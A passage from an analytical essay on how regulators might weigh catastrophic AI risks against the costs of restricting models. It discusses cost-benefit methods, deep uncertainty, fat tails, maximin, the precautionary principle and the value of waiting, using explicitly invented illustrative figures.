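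Jones told Stanford GSB (2026) that we don't quite know how large the risk is, but that even a 1% probability would justify action on a large economic scale. But the $100,000 per person is the value of removing the whole risk. If the spending removed only a tenth of it, the justified amount would fall to $10,000 per person, or about 0.5% of GDP a year. Jones acknowledges that the justified amount depends on how effective the spending is, and nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research lowers the risk.

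He compares AI with Covid in slides for the NBER, a US economic research organisation. By his estimate, the United States in effect spent 4% of GDP to reduce a mortality risk of 0.3%. He treats this as a precedent for spending heavily on AI risk, but the same figures can also count against his method. A VSL of $10 million would have justified spending up to $30,000 per person to remove a 0.3% risk, but 4% of current output is only about $3,400 per person. Either the country spent far too little on Covid, the measures removed only part of the risk, or people value protection less than the VSL implies.

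The slides also show how much the results can depend on assumptions about preferences. Jones asks how large an existential risk people should accept in return for much faster economic growth. The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. They should accept a 33% risk if it loses value slowly, but 2% or less if it loses value faster. Economists use both assumptions, and neither comes from evidence about AI.

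Faster growth could also bring cures for cancer and heart disease. If AI halved death rates, Jones finds that even the more cautious people should accept a risk of about 25%, because dying of cancer is no better for them than dying in an AI catastrophe. A regulator that restricts a model should therefore count lost medical progress as part of the burden. In the four-control example, suspension costs $10 billion a year. Delaying a treatment that would have saved 1,000 people would add $13 billion.

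### The catastrophes that regulatory review misses

Shulman and Thornley think many precautions would pass the tests that agencies already use. The legal scholar Livermore (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk Review*, explains why agencies rarely apply those tests to catastrophes. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the part of the president's budget office that reviews rules, examines costs and benefits only after an agency has decided which rules to propose, and it has very little influence over that decision. If no agency proposes a rule against a danger, no one is required to calculate the cost of leaving it unaddressed.

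Livermore calls it a caricature to say that agencies always try to regulate too much. If they did, this arrangement would work well, because OIRA would only need to restrain them. But agencies have limited staff and money, and they respond to courts, Congress, interest groups and the latest accident. Courts rarely help, since judges ask whether a rule is reasonable, not whether the agency should have worked on something more important. People can petition an agency for a rule and sue if it refuses, as happened with greenhouse gases in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), but someone outside the agency has to notice the danger and pay for the case.

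The executive order that restored the 2003 Circular also includes a ten-for-one rule. The National Law Review reports that the Department of Transportation must now identify at least ten existing regulatory burdens to revoke for every significant new regulation. This discourages an agency from starting work on a new regulation even if the benefits far exceed the costs.

Livermore proposes that OIRA lead a regular, government-wide review of catastrophic risks. OIRA would work with other agencies, and take public comments at least once, to find precautions whose benefits justify their costs. It could recommend research funding or new laws as well as regulations. The first review would cover a backlog of neglected risks, and later ones would update it. OIRA has done similar work. Under President George W. Bush it sent agencies "prompt letters" urging them to take up worthwhile measures, and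 under President Obama it had them look for existing rules to revise.

Livermore concedes that OIRA is already overstretched and would need more money from Congress. A harder problem is his claim that the main barriers are institutional and that many precautions would pass a cost-benefit test with current methods. This is plausible for pandemics, where Shulman and Thornley can use an observed frequency. But a review of restrictions on AI models would soon lack the same numbers as the regulator with four controls. It could still publish break-even figures so that agencies know which estimates to improve first.

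Writing in 2022, Livermore expected catastrophic risks to come mostly from government inaction. The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was a government action, so a review designed to find neglected dangers would not have examined it unless the review also covered emergency action against individual developers.

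## Where pricing fails

To price a catastrophe, an analyst multiplies its probability by the loss in money. She may have no basis for estimating the probability. The total may depend almost entirely on the worst outcomes, which she knows least about. The loss may be too large to value with prices that economists derive from small risks, or it may include something nobody can buy, such as a say in one's own government. A regulator needs to know which of these problems it faces, because better forecasts help with an unknown probability but can't price something that has no market.

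### Probabilities without grounds

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight separated risk from uncertainty. A casino faces risk because it can calculate the odds on a roulette wheel, while a firm launching a product unlike any before it faces uncertainty because it can list the possible outcomes but has no basis for giving odds. Keynes's examples of uncertainty in 1937 included the prospect of a European war. Decision theorists now call an outcome deeply uncertain when nobody can justify a probability for it. Cost-benefit analysis needs probabilities to calculate expected losses. If an AI-assisted pandemic is deeply uncertain, a regulator has no expected loss to compare with the burden of a restriction.

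The economist Milton Friedman replied that people behave as if they had assigned a probability to everything. Phillips-Robins gives the example of commuters who say nobody can put odds on a terrorist attack on the New York subway tomorrow. They still take the train, which they probably wouldn't do if they thought an attack was likely.

The Dutch book argument goes further and is meant to show that refusing to use probabilities is irrational. Suppose an official trades tickets on whether a major AI-assisted attack will happen this year. One ticket pays $1 if it happens and the other pays $1 if it doesn't. If she thinks 60 cents is a fair price for each, a bookmaker can sell her both for $1.20, and she will collect only $1 whatever happens. She loses 20 cents because her prices imply chances that add up to 1.2, when the two chances must add up to 1. Anyone whose prices break the rules of probability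 is open to a guaranteed loss like this, which gamblers call a Dutch book.

The argument requires her to take one side of every bet. But she might pay at most 20 cents for the attack ticket and sell it for no less than 60, and pay at most 40 cents for the other ticket and sell it for no less than 80. A bookmaker who sold her both would receive 60 cents and owe her $1, and one who bought both would pay $1.40 and collect $1. These prices protect her from a sure loss, even though they only place the chance of attack between 20% and 60%. So the Dutch book argument shows that her estimates must be consistent, but not that she needs a single number.

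People's choices don't always fit a single probability either. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described two urns of 100 balls, one with 50 red and 50 black, the other with an unknown mix of the two. Many people would rather bet on the known urn whether they are betting on red or on black. When they bet on red, they act as if fewer than half the balls in the other urn were red, and when they bet on black, as if fewer than half were black. No set of probabilities allows both, so Friedman's "as if" fails for these people.

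Phillips-Robins relies on the point that officials must decide anyway, but officials can make a decision without having grounds for the probabilities it implies. The legal scholars Jacob Gersen and Adrian Vermeule, whom Phillips-Robins quotes, argue that probabilities extracted in this way can lack "any credible epistemic warrant". The philosopher Jon Elster illustrated the point by saying that a political scientist could give odds on whether Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would act on them.

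Phillips-Robins concludes from such cases that officials should make better estimates, since rules of thumb are subject to the same biases as guesses about probability. Weather forecasters did improve their estimates, but they find out every day whether they were right. Nobody has a comparable record for AI catastrophes, so more work on an estimate may make it more precise without making it more accurate.

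His practical proposal is stronger than his claim that deep uncertainty is incoherent. He wants Circular A-4 to direct agencies to quantify catastrophic risks as far as they can and to publish a detailed written case alongside the figures. A reader who distrusts the probability can still check how the attack is supposed to happen and why the control would stop it. An agency could also give a range instead of a single figure. If the best control changes within the range, officials can't choose on the figures alone and have to give their other reasons.

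### Dark speculation

A range of estimates doesn't help with a disaster that nobody has thought of. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that AI poses this harder problem. A regulator may not know how often a new drug will damage the liver, but doctors know what liver damage looks like and what it costs. Nobody has a list of the possible harms from AI and what each would cost. People also tend to assume that the worst event they remember is the worst that can happen.

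Carpenter and colleagues propose a method borrowed from terrorism insurance. A US government programme asks insurers to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. One scenario describes a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta, and specifies the wind speed and the size of the affected area. For AI, an agency would write a scenario in similar detail, and a separate group of underwriters would estimate how often such an event might occur and how much it would cost. The agency would add the result to estimates for events that have already happened and publish the new total. It would then write another scenario, so that each round moves one catastrophe from those that "God alone knows" to those that people have imagined.

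The table shows the arithmetic with invented figures.

| Event | Status | Frequency | Average loss | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted hacking of companies | Observed | 2 a year | $0.25 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Attack on a regional power grid | Imagined | Once in 500 years | $200 billion | $0.4 billion |
| Engineered epidemic | Imagined | Once in 2,000 years | $2 trillion | $1 billion |

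An analyst who looked only at past events would estimate the expected loss at $0.5 billion a year, compared with $1.9 billion in the full table. Casually allowing for a quarter of the imagined losses would raise the estimate to only $0.85 billion.

A regulator choosing between access restrictions could use the scenarios as well as the totals. A well-written scenario shows what each person and machine does at every step, so readers can see where a filter or identity check would have interrupted the attack and where it would have come too late.

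The totals deserve less trust. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that imagined losses are not checked against real ones. When they add errors to their model, they assume the errors average out to zero. But underwriters who had all read the same alarming or reassuring reports would err in the same direction, and more rounds wouldn't correct the error. Adding detail to a story also makes it less probable but often makes it feel more probable, so underwriters should estimate the whole class of similar attacks rather than one attack on a particular street corner.

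Carpenter and colleagues also consider how an overly fearful estimate could lead a regulator to delay a useful technology. They argue that the method can restrain such fears because someone has to explain how a disaster would happen before assigning it a probability. But an agency that had worked through fifty scenarios might become too confident that it had covered everything. The model also assumes that the average loss from each kind of catastrophe is finite, which sets aside Weitzman's problem of rare and enormous losses.

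### Fat tails and the dismal theorem

Extreme values can dominate the average of a fat-tailed distribution, whereas under a bell curve they are so rare that they barely affect it. Phillips-Robins gives the example of American share prices, whose largest monthly fall between 1871 and 2021 was 26.4% and whose largest rise was 50.3%. A bell curve with the same average and spread would have led investors to expect extremes of only about 15% and 16%. Pandemics also have a fat tail, and the few deadliest account for most of the deaths.

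Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that a fat tail can break cost-benefit analysis. He wrote about the climate, but his reasoning covers any catastrophe with few past cases and no clear limit on the damage. It goes as follows:

1. Let C be future consumption as a multiple of today's, after any damage, and let Y = ln C. An extra dollar is worth more to people who have less. In the standard model its value is C^(−η), where η measures aversion to risk. With η = 2, an extra dollar is worth four times as much to people whose consumption has halved.
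2. To secure one extra unit of future consumption, society would give up β × E[e^(−ηY)] today. E stands for the average over all possible futures, and β discounts for time.
3. If Y follows a bell curve with a known mean μ and a known spread s, this amount is finite and equals β × exp(−ημ + ½η²s²).
4. But nobody knows s. People have to estimate it from a limited number of observations, and they must allow for the chance that it is larger than it looks. Averaging over the possible values of s turns the bell curve into a fatter-tailed one called Student's t. With ten observations and a standard assumption about prior knowledge, the chance of a result more than five spreads below the mean rises from about 1 in 3.5 million to about 1 in 3,700.
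5. Far out in this tail, the value of an extra dollar grows faster than the probability shrinks. As ln C falls from −5 to −10, consumption drops from 0.7% of today's level to 0.005%. The probability density falls by a factor of about 2,000, but an extra dollar becomes about 22,000 times as valuable. The next doubling makes the imbalance far worse, so the average in step 2 is infinite.

More observations limit the problem to more extreme outcomes, but no finite number removes it, because catastrophes are rare by definition and ordinary years reveal little about them. Taken literally, the result implies that society should give up almost everything today to protect the future.

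Weitzman did not take it literally. To get a finite answer, he assumed a lowest possible level of consumption, the equivalent of death for a society. He tied this level to λ, a counterpart of the VSL for a whole civilisation, measured in multiples of one person's yearly consumption. With η = 2, his formulas imply that avoiding a probability q of ruin is worth this share of consumption:

w = qλ / (1 + qλ)

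| λ | Lowest possible consumption | Share worth giving up to avoid a 0.5% chance of ruin |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% of today's | 33% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% of today's | 83% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% of today's | 98% |

The value of a statistical life is ordinarily roughly 100 times yearly consumption. Weitzman thought the equivalent figure for a civilisation, λ, must be much larger, but nobody knows by how much. His dismal theorem is that the value of protecting the future grows without limit as λ does, however many observations people have. The result of a cost-benefit analysis therefore depends on an upper bound for λ that the analyst has to invent.

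Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, agreed that Weitzman had made an important point about how analysts choose distributions, but concluded that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many uncertain situations don't meet. In a later draft, Nordhaus (2010) wrote that these conditions concern people's aversion to risk as well as the structure of the uncertainty. A thin enough tail, or a limit on how bad things can get, makes the expected loss finite.

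Another economist, Antony Millner, examined the main criticisms in 2013 and found the objection to Weitzman's utility function the most persuasive. In the standard model, welfare falls towards minus infinity as consumption approaches zero, so people would pay almost anything to avoid the slightest chance of ruin. But people accept small risks of death for modest rewards every time they drive. Millner therefore looked at ways of measuring welfare that treat death explicitly rather than as extremely low consumption.

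Weitzman had anticipated such replies. He wrote that anyone can remove the infinity by capping the losses or choosing another utility function, but the remaining finite number may be enormous and will depend on the cap. He thought that analysts who ignore the tail should have to justify doing so.

Nordhaus is right that the infinity is a special case, and it can't describe an AI catastrophe, because the death toll can't exceed the world's population. But much simpler models also depend on a cap. Suppose an AI-assisted attack kills at least 50 people, the threshold in the US bills, and the chance that it kills more than x people is √(50/x). That gives a 7% chance of more than 10,000 deaths and a 0.7% chance of more than a million. The average death toll then depends on the largest toll the analyst allows.

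| Largest possible death toll | Average deaths per attack | Average loss at $13 million per death |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 14,000 | $0.2 trillion |
| 100 million | 141,000 | $1.8 trillion |
| 8 billion | 1.26 million | $16 trillion |

In the four-control example, vetting became worth its extra cost once the loss exceeded $2.4 trillion. A regulator that assumed an attack could kill at most 100 million people would therefore choose identity checks, while one that assumed a maximum of 8 billion would choose vetting. The two regulators disagree only about the worst 1 in 1,400 attacks, and experience with smaller attacks would not show which is right. The remedy is to publish the result for several assumed maximums and to look for physical limits, such as how fast a virus can spread, that rule some out.

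Weitzman thought only some frightening scenarios deserve this treatment. Astronomers have enough data to estimate the odds of a large asteroid strike closely. For genetically modified crops, he relied on general knowledge, since countless mutations have already occurred in nature without producing a plant that overruns everything. He mentioned "runaway computer systems" among a few other possible catastrophes, but his intuition in 2009 was that climate change was more worrying than any of them. By his criteria, AI resembles the climate more than asteroids, because it has neither a long record nor a well-tested theory that puts an upper limit on the possible damage.

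### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

A very small probability of an enormous loss can dominate a cost-benefit calculation even when both the probability and the loss are known and finite. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion or more. Some scientists had suggested that a particle accelerator might create a strange form of matter that would destroy the Earth. At Posner's minimum figure, even a 1 in 10 million chance of this has an expected cost of $60 million. If suggesting a disaster were enough to give it such a probability, anyone could stop any project by suggesting that it might cause one.

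Ignoring small probabilities is harder to defend than it sounds. A 99.999% chance of saving a million lives is better than the certainty of saving one, and a slightly smaller chance of saving vastly more people seems better still. Phillips-Robins points out that accepting every such step leads to preferring a minute chance of an enormous benefit over the certainty of saving one life, so anyone who rejects that conclusion has to say which step was wrong.

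He finds a partial solution in Bayesian statistics, which combines a new estimate with what people already knew. Suppose that similar programmes typically prevent or cause about 10 deaths, and that the error in any new estimate is as large as the estimate itself. In a simple model with bell curves, a claim that a programme will save 10 lives then implies an expected 5 lives saved. A claim of 100 implies only 1, and a claim of 1,000 implies 0.1, because larger claims are more likely to be mistaken.

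Discounting claims of huge losses works well against an eccentric's claim about strange matter. It works less well for pandemics, which have caused huge losses before, so past experience gives much less reason to discount a large claim. An AI-assisted pandemic would combine a familiar kind of loss with an untested cause, so the regulator would need separate evidence about whether a model helps attackers.

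### Prices for small risks and the loss of a society

The value of a statistical life (VSL) reflects what people pay to avoid small risks. At a VSL of $13 million, a person would pay $1.3 million to avoid a 1 in 10 risk of death, but most people don't have that much. The lives of 330 million Americans would come to $4.3 quadrillion, which no one could pay because it is more than 100 times what the country produces in a year.

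*Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) reports estimates of the VSL ranging from 3 to 10 times lifetime consumption. The next table uses a VSL of six times lifetime consumption. It compares simple multiplication with what a person would give up under the formula for w above, with λ = 6 and consumption measured over a lifetime.

| Risk of death removed | Share of lifetime consumption by multiplying the VSL | Share the person would give up |
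|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.06% | 0.06% |
| 1 in 100 | 6% | 5.7% |
| 1 in 10 | 60% | 37.5% |
| 1 in 2 | 300% | 75% |

Multiplying expected deaths by the value of a statistical life (VSL) fails when each person's risk is large, whatever the total number of deaths. A 1% chance of an attack that kills a million Americans gives each of them a risk of about 1 in 33,000, so the VSL works normally. It also works tolerably for the 1% extinction risk that Jones considers. It breaks down for someone who believes AI has a 50% chance of killing everybody. Asking how much money people would accept to bear such a risk doesn't help, because many would refuse any sum.

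The VSL also leaves out what survivors lose when many people die at once, even if each person's risk is small. A roofer who accepts dangerous work for higher pay assumes that if he falls, his family will still have schools, shops and a hospital. If half the country died, the survivors would lose many of those things as well. Adding up 330 million separate payments misses this loss because each payer assumes that nearly everyone else survives. An analyst can estimate some of it by modelling the collapse of trade and public services, but she then needs a price for the end of a society, which Weitzman could not supply.

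Large losses also interfere with one another. Martin and Pindyck imagine two catastrophes that will certainly happen at a future date unless society prevents them, each of which halves consumption. Preventing either one costs 35% of consumption, now and at that date. With η = 2, preventing one is worth 40% of consumption and preventing both is worth 60%. Taken one at a time, each passes the cost-benefit test, because 40% is more than 35%. But once society has paid for the first, preventing the second is worth only

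(0.60 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 33%

of what remains, which is less than it costs. Society does best by preventing one and living with the other, since the first sacrifice makes every further dollar more painful to give up. The two catastrophes also affect each other's value in the opposite direction. If only one of them threatened, preventing it would be worth 33%. The other raises this to 40%, because people who expect to be poorer have more reason to protect what they will have left.

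Martin and Pindyck then apply a fuller model to seven dangers, using figures that they call speculative. Preventing all seven would be worth 34% of consumption, although the separate values add up to 46%. With η = 2, society should prevent a severe virus, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods and storms, but not earthquakes or a climate catastrophe. With η = 4, it should prevent a climate catastrophe too, but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes, even though preventing any one of these three is worth more than it costs. In another of their examples, the best single catastrophe to prevent is not part of the best pair to prevent. A government therefore can't just start with the worst danger and work down the list.

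This problem matters less for access restrictions than for larger policies. The four controls cost between $0.2 billion and $10 billion a year, or at most about 0.03% of US output. A regulator can assess a measure of that size without comparing it with other policies. A government that considered halting AI development would have to compare giving up years of economic growth with everything else it might do about pandemics and nuclear war.

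### Values without a market

Some of the things at stake in AI policy have no price, whether the loss is small or catastrophic. Identity checks reduce privacy, and blocks on virology questions limit freedom of inquiry. If people lost control over powerful AI systems, they would lose self-government too, even if nobody died.

Economists can ask people how much they would pay to protect such things, but the total may be too low if they ask only an AI company's customers. If the company keeps records of a journalist's questions, her sources may stop talking to her, and readers who aren't customers would lose her reporting too. A wider survey could correct this by including those readers.

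The incommensurability argument is more fundamental. Putting a price on privacy implies that some sum of money would exactly make up for losing it. According to this argument, no such sum exists for certain values, so any total that includes a price for them misrepresents what people lose.

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz offered a test for whether two options are equal in value. Suppose legislators compare anonymous access to a model with identity checks that prevent some crime, and judge neither better. If the two were exactly equal, a small improvement to the checks, such as preventing one more minor fraud, would make them the better option. If the legislators still think neither is better, the options were not equal, and a single scale can't represent their judgment. Raz also argued that refusing to trade can be part of valuing something. For example, being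 a good friend involves refusing to sell a friend for any sum of money. Most democracies ban the sale of votes on similar grounds, even when both buyer and seller are willing.

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who ran OIRA from 2009 to 2012, accepts much of this. In *Incommensurability and Valuation in Law* (1994), he argued that some goods can't be measured on one scale without distorting how people value them. But he thought people could still choose between such goods rationally, since they do so all the time and can explain why. A legislature that rejects identity checks has traded some safety for privacy even if it doesn't say so, and saying so lets voters object. President Obama's 2011 order on regulation, issued while Sunstein was at OIRA, allows agencies to discuss in words values that are "difficult or impossible to quantify", including human dignity and fairness.

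Sunstein is right that choices involve trade-offs, but a trade-off doesn't establish a price. If a legislature rejected an identity check that would have saved ten lives, an observer who valued each life at $13 million could calculate that the legislature had valued privacy at more than $130 million. But rejecting the check wouldn't commit the legislators to giving up that privacy for $131 million.

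The incommensurability argument also proves less than some of its supporters want. If privacy always came before safety, a government could not require a one-minute identity check even to prevent a pandemic. People can often compare a small loss of one value with a large loss of another without a common scale. They struggle when both losses are large, and a price then hides the difficulty without resolving it. Officials can instead report each effect in its own terms, such as how many people must identify themselves, how long the company keeps their data and how many attacks the check should stop. They can then drop any control that does worse than another on every count. Elected representatives are better placed than analysts to choose among the rest, because voters can remove them.

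### The unpriced costs of restrictions

Supporters of a restriction often point out that nobody can price the disaster it might prevent, but opponents can say the same about the benefits it blocks. Nobody knows which medical discoveries researchers would have made with the biology answers that Fable 5's filters blocked, or which attacks defenders outside Project Glasswing would have stopped with Mythos.

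These losses can be large. On Shulman and Thornley's figures, a pandemic as damaging as Covid has a 1% chance of happening in any year and would cost $16 trillion. Suppose that limiting a model to vetted partners slowed vaccine research and made the next such pandemic just 1% more costly. The expected loss would be

0.01 × 0.01 × $16 trillion = $1.6 billion a year,

which would add more than half to the $3 billion burden of vetting in the four-control example. The figure of 1% is invented, and nobody has measured the real one.

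Allowing access and restricting it can also both have fat tails. A model that helps an attacker design a virus might also help a laboratory design the treatment, and a flaw that defenders fail to repair because they lack access might later shut down a power grid. Phillips-Robins gives similar examples from other fields. Research on new viruses might prevent the next pandemic or start it, and missile defences might make a nuclear war less deadly or provoke one. Precaution alone can't decide such cases, because each option could lead to catastrophe.

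Restrictions can threaten self-government as well as protect it. If only a few companies and government agencies can use the most capable models, they gain an advantage over everyone else that has no market price, and some may use it to entrench themselves. A government that approves the users can favour its allies, and a company that controls access can hold back its rivals, as Anthropic briefly did with its hidden limit on language-model research. But withholding a model from the public may also keep it from a group that wants to seize power.

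The absence of a price is therefore not in itself an argument for or against a restriction. It would be inconsistent to count an unpriced pandemic against a model while ignoring unpriced delays to medical research, or to do the reverse. But the harm a restriction causes is often easier to study than the harm it prevents. Officials can find out how many laboratories a filter has blocked and ask what each was trying to do, whereas they may learn very little about the attackers it turned away. Deep uncertainty therefore doesn't excuse a regulator from studying the harm its restrictions cause.

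## Decision rules for catastrophes that cannot be priced

A regulator that can't estimate a catastrophe's probability or price its losses still has to decide whether to restrict the model that might cause it. Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) notes that decision science has no agreed method for analysing uncertain catastrophes.

Suppose a new model can guide a novice through making a contagious virus and also help researchers design vaccines. If anyone can use it, an attacker might start a pandemic that kills 20 million people. If the regulator restricts it, the vaccine for the next natural pandemic might arrive months later, and 5 million more people might die. Both figures are invented, and nobody can say how likely either outcome is.

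### Maximin

Under the maximin rule, a decision-maker chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The regulator would restrict the model, because 5 million deaths are fewer than 20 million. It would not need probabilities to decide this.

The philosopher John Rawls used maximin in his theory of justice, but he thought it made most sense when the chooser can't assign probabilities, cares very little about gaining more than the cautious option guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst outcomes of the other options. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner turned these conditions into a rule for regulators. He illustrated it with two gambles, one in which you either receive $100 or get shot, and another in which you either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, the second gamble looks much more sensible. Gardiner added that regulators should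 consider only realistic threats.

Gardiner argued that climate change met the conditions because the world economy could manage the cost of stabilising emissions. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, disagrees, arguing that following maximin on climate change would almost certainly make energy far more expensive and increase poverty. Sunstein also thinks Gardiner's other example, genetically modified crops, now looks badly out of date.

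The vaccine model fails Rawls's second condition, since nobody can care very little about 5 million lives. The narrower question of whether to give anonymous users step-by-step help with making a virus could meet all three conditions, because those users rarely have a legitimate need for it and vetted researchers could still get it. Sunstein notes that maximin risks being trivial in such cases, because anyone would pay $1 to remove a possible catastrophe. Even so, a regulator could use maximin to settle many precautions that give up little, without arguing about probabilities.

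The economist John Harsanyi objected in 1975 that maximin leads to absurd choices in ordinary life. Suppose a New Yorker can take a dull, badly paid job at home or an excellent one in Chicago that she can reach only by plane. The plane might crash, so under maximin she has to take the dull job, however safe flying is. Harsanyi thought people should weigh outcomes by their probabilities, and treat outcomes as equally likely if they have no reason to think one more likely than another.

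Sunstein rejects the related charge that maximin assumes infinite risk aversion, arguing that the charge presupposes probabilities, whereas maximin is meant for choices without them. He also calls it arbitrary to assume equal odds, because someone who knows nothing about the odds has no more reason to assume equal ones than any others. These arguments defend maximin only when the regulator knows nothing about the odds, which Sunstein accepts is rare. If officials knew that the chance of an attack was between 0.02% and 0.05%, Harsanyi's objection would apply again, because maximin would require the same sacrifice as if the chance were 90%.

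The result also depends on which scenarios the regulator includes. If attackers could use another company's model, the worst outcome of a restriction would be the same attack followed by a late vaccine. That might kill 25 million people, compared with 20 million if the model were available, so the regulator would have to release it. Gardiner's requirement that threats be realistic doesn't settle which scenario to use. As Sunstein observes, anyone who dismisses an outcome as unrealistic has already judged its probability.

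In an earlier article, *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein concluded that maximin was generally a bad rule for regulators because it was likely to reduce well-being. He now suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much people lose by avoiding it. For example, a new technology might bring net benefits of $2 billion a year at best and a net loss of $10 million at worst. A regulator following maximin would ban it, although a country could easily absorb the loss. A society that faced many possible catastrophes might also spend so much on removing the first that it had nothing left for a very bad outcome with a 90% chance.

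Sunstein offers no formula for the hardest cases, but he thinks strong protective measures are reasonable if the catastrophe would be genuine and waiting for more information would be imprudent, even if society ends up taking too many precautions. This is good advice when excessive precaution costs only money, but here it could lead to 5 million deaths.

### The precautionary principle

In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty was no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. This weak form of the precautionary principle rules out uncertainty as an excuse for doing nothing, but it doesn't specify what a regulator should do about the vaccine model.

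*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock 2026) describes a strong form of the precautionary principle, under which nobody may do anything that might endanger public health or safety without first proving it safe. It also notes that the EU's version requires officials to weigh the costs of regulating against the costs of not regulating. The AI Act's code of practice for general-purpose models invokes the EU's version, but that version still requires cost-benefit analysis.

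Sunstein has long argued that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids every option. It would forbid both releasing the vaccine model and restricting it, because neither the developer nor the regulator can prove that their own choice is safe. The principle seems to give an answer only because people notice the danger from the new technology and overlook the danger of going without it.

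Defenders can limit the principle to harms that are both catastrophic and irreversible, which works when only one option could cause such a harm. If a model could help someone make a virus but was otherwise useful only for writing advertisements, the regulator could restrict it without risking a second catastrophe. But the limit doesn't help with the vaccine model, because deaths from a late vaccine are as irreversible as deaths from an attack.

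Winter and Bullock make a similar point about the claim that extinction is an infinite loss and therefore outweighs any finite benefit. A powerful AI system might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, so restricting it could cause an equally large loss. They prefer to rely on the observation that new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run. That record is weak evidence about the worst risks, because it can't include a technology that ended society.

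The limited principle does highlight that publishing a model's weights, unlike restricting the model, is irreversible.

### The value of waiting

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed why this difference matters by studying decisions that are hard or impossible to undo, such as building over a natural area. If the decision-maker expects to learn more, the expected benefits of the irreversible option must exceed its expected costs by enough to make up for losing the chance to act on what she learns.

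Suppose a developer can publish a model's weights now or spend a year testing whether the model helps novices make viruses. Publishing would save 10,000 lives a year through faster medical research. But there is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case attackers would use it to kill 150,000 people in the second year. The table shows the expected result of each choice over two years, again with invented figures.

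| Choice | Calculation | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| Never publish | none | 0 |
| Publish now | 2 × 10,000 − 0.1 × 150,000 | 5,000 |
| Test for a year, publish if safe | 0.9 × 10,000 | 9,000 |
| Host the model while testing, withdraw it if dangerous | 10,000 + 0.9 × 10,000 | 19,000 |

A developer that compared only the first two rows would publish now, but waiting saves 4,000 more lives. With these stakes, the same mistake is possible whenever the chance of danger is between about 7% and 13%. Below that range, publishing now really is better than waiting, and above it even the simple comparison favours never publishing. Hosting is best because the developer can reverse it. (The last row assumes that a hosted model helps researchers as much as published weights would, and that attackers need more than a year to prepare.)

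Waiting can also be risky. Suppose there is also a 1% chance each year of a natural pandemic in which the model would save a million lives. Each year of access then saves an additional 10,000 lives on average. Publishing now would save 25,000 lives on average and waiting would save 18,000, so publishing now becomes the better of the two. Hosting still saves the most, at 38,000. As Sunstein notes, Circular A-4 allows agencies to defer a decision when they lack data but warns that delay has costs too.

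### Limited testing before wide release

A regulator can also learn by letting a limited number of people use a model. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, analyse this choice in an economic model with two periods. In the first, the regulator permits full release if the expected harm is small enough and otherwise caps the number of users. In the second, it uses what the test revealed to approve the system or withdraw it. The best number of testers is

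n = κ × (αΛN / κ)^(1/(1 − α)), up to a maximum of κ.

N is the population, and κ is the number of testers that guarantees useful information. α is between 0 and 1, and the lower it is, the more likely a small test is to be informative. Λ is the expected future gain from the information divided by the expected net harm of adding a tester. With N = 10 million, κ = 100,000, α = ½ and Λ = 0.01, the regulator should allow 25,000 testers. If the expected net harm of adding a tester doubled, Λ would halve and the number of testers allowed would fall to 6,250.

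Guerreiro and colleagues find that a cap works better than an ordinary tax because developers may be more optimistic than the regulator. An optimistic developer expects to pay little under a tax on actual damage, so the tax deters it too little. A tax on expected damage would have to depend on what each developer privately believes, and developers would pretend to be pessimistic to lower their bills. A cap works whatever they believe. Taxing damage afterwards is even less effective for a pandemic, because no company could pay for the losses.

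This argument supports trials of hosted models much more than it supports publishing weights. Guerreiro and colleagues generally assume that the regulator can withdraw the system. They model irreversible release by giving the second period no weight, so the regulator permits release if expected benefits at least equal expected harms. This leaves out the value of waiting that Arrow, Fisher and Henry identified.

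The model also assumes that harm grows in proportion to the number of users. One attacker is enough to release a virus, so who the testers are matters more than how many there are. Vetting testers makes the trial safer, but vetted biologists can show only what the AI system can do, so the regulator learns little about how attackers would use it.

### Radical optionality and restraint

Winter and Bullock want governments to keep their own options open. Their strategy, which they call radical optionality, is to avoid burdensome rules for now while building up the ability to regulate well later. It rests on four assumptions:

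- AI could transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, possibly within ten years.
- Nobody knows what its benefits and risks will be or how best to manage them.
- Its importance for national security will eventually require some government oversight.
- Governments need years to build the institutions for that oversight.

They would require developers to report safety information, protect employees who disclose dangers, and pay for government testing and expert staff. They also want definitions that regulators can update quickly. A California bill vetoed in 2024 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model.

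Most of these measures barely affect users, so they would easily satisfy a least-burden duty. They would also help a regulator find out sooner whether the vaccine model helps novices. But the regulator would still need a rule for what to do if tests confirmed both the danger and the benefit. It could also lose the option of restricting the model if the developer published the weights first. Winter and Bullock propose security standards against theft, but compliance would be voluntary, and the standards wouldn't stop a developer from publishing the weights.

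They argue that governments should spend almost without limit on these preparations, because even a 5% chance of helping would be worth many times the money spent. They don't apply the same reasoning to restrictions on AI development, since the benefits lost could be as large as the risks avoided. They also exclude broader emergency powers, which governments might abuse.

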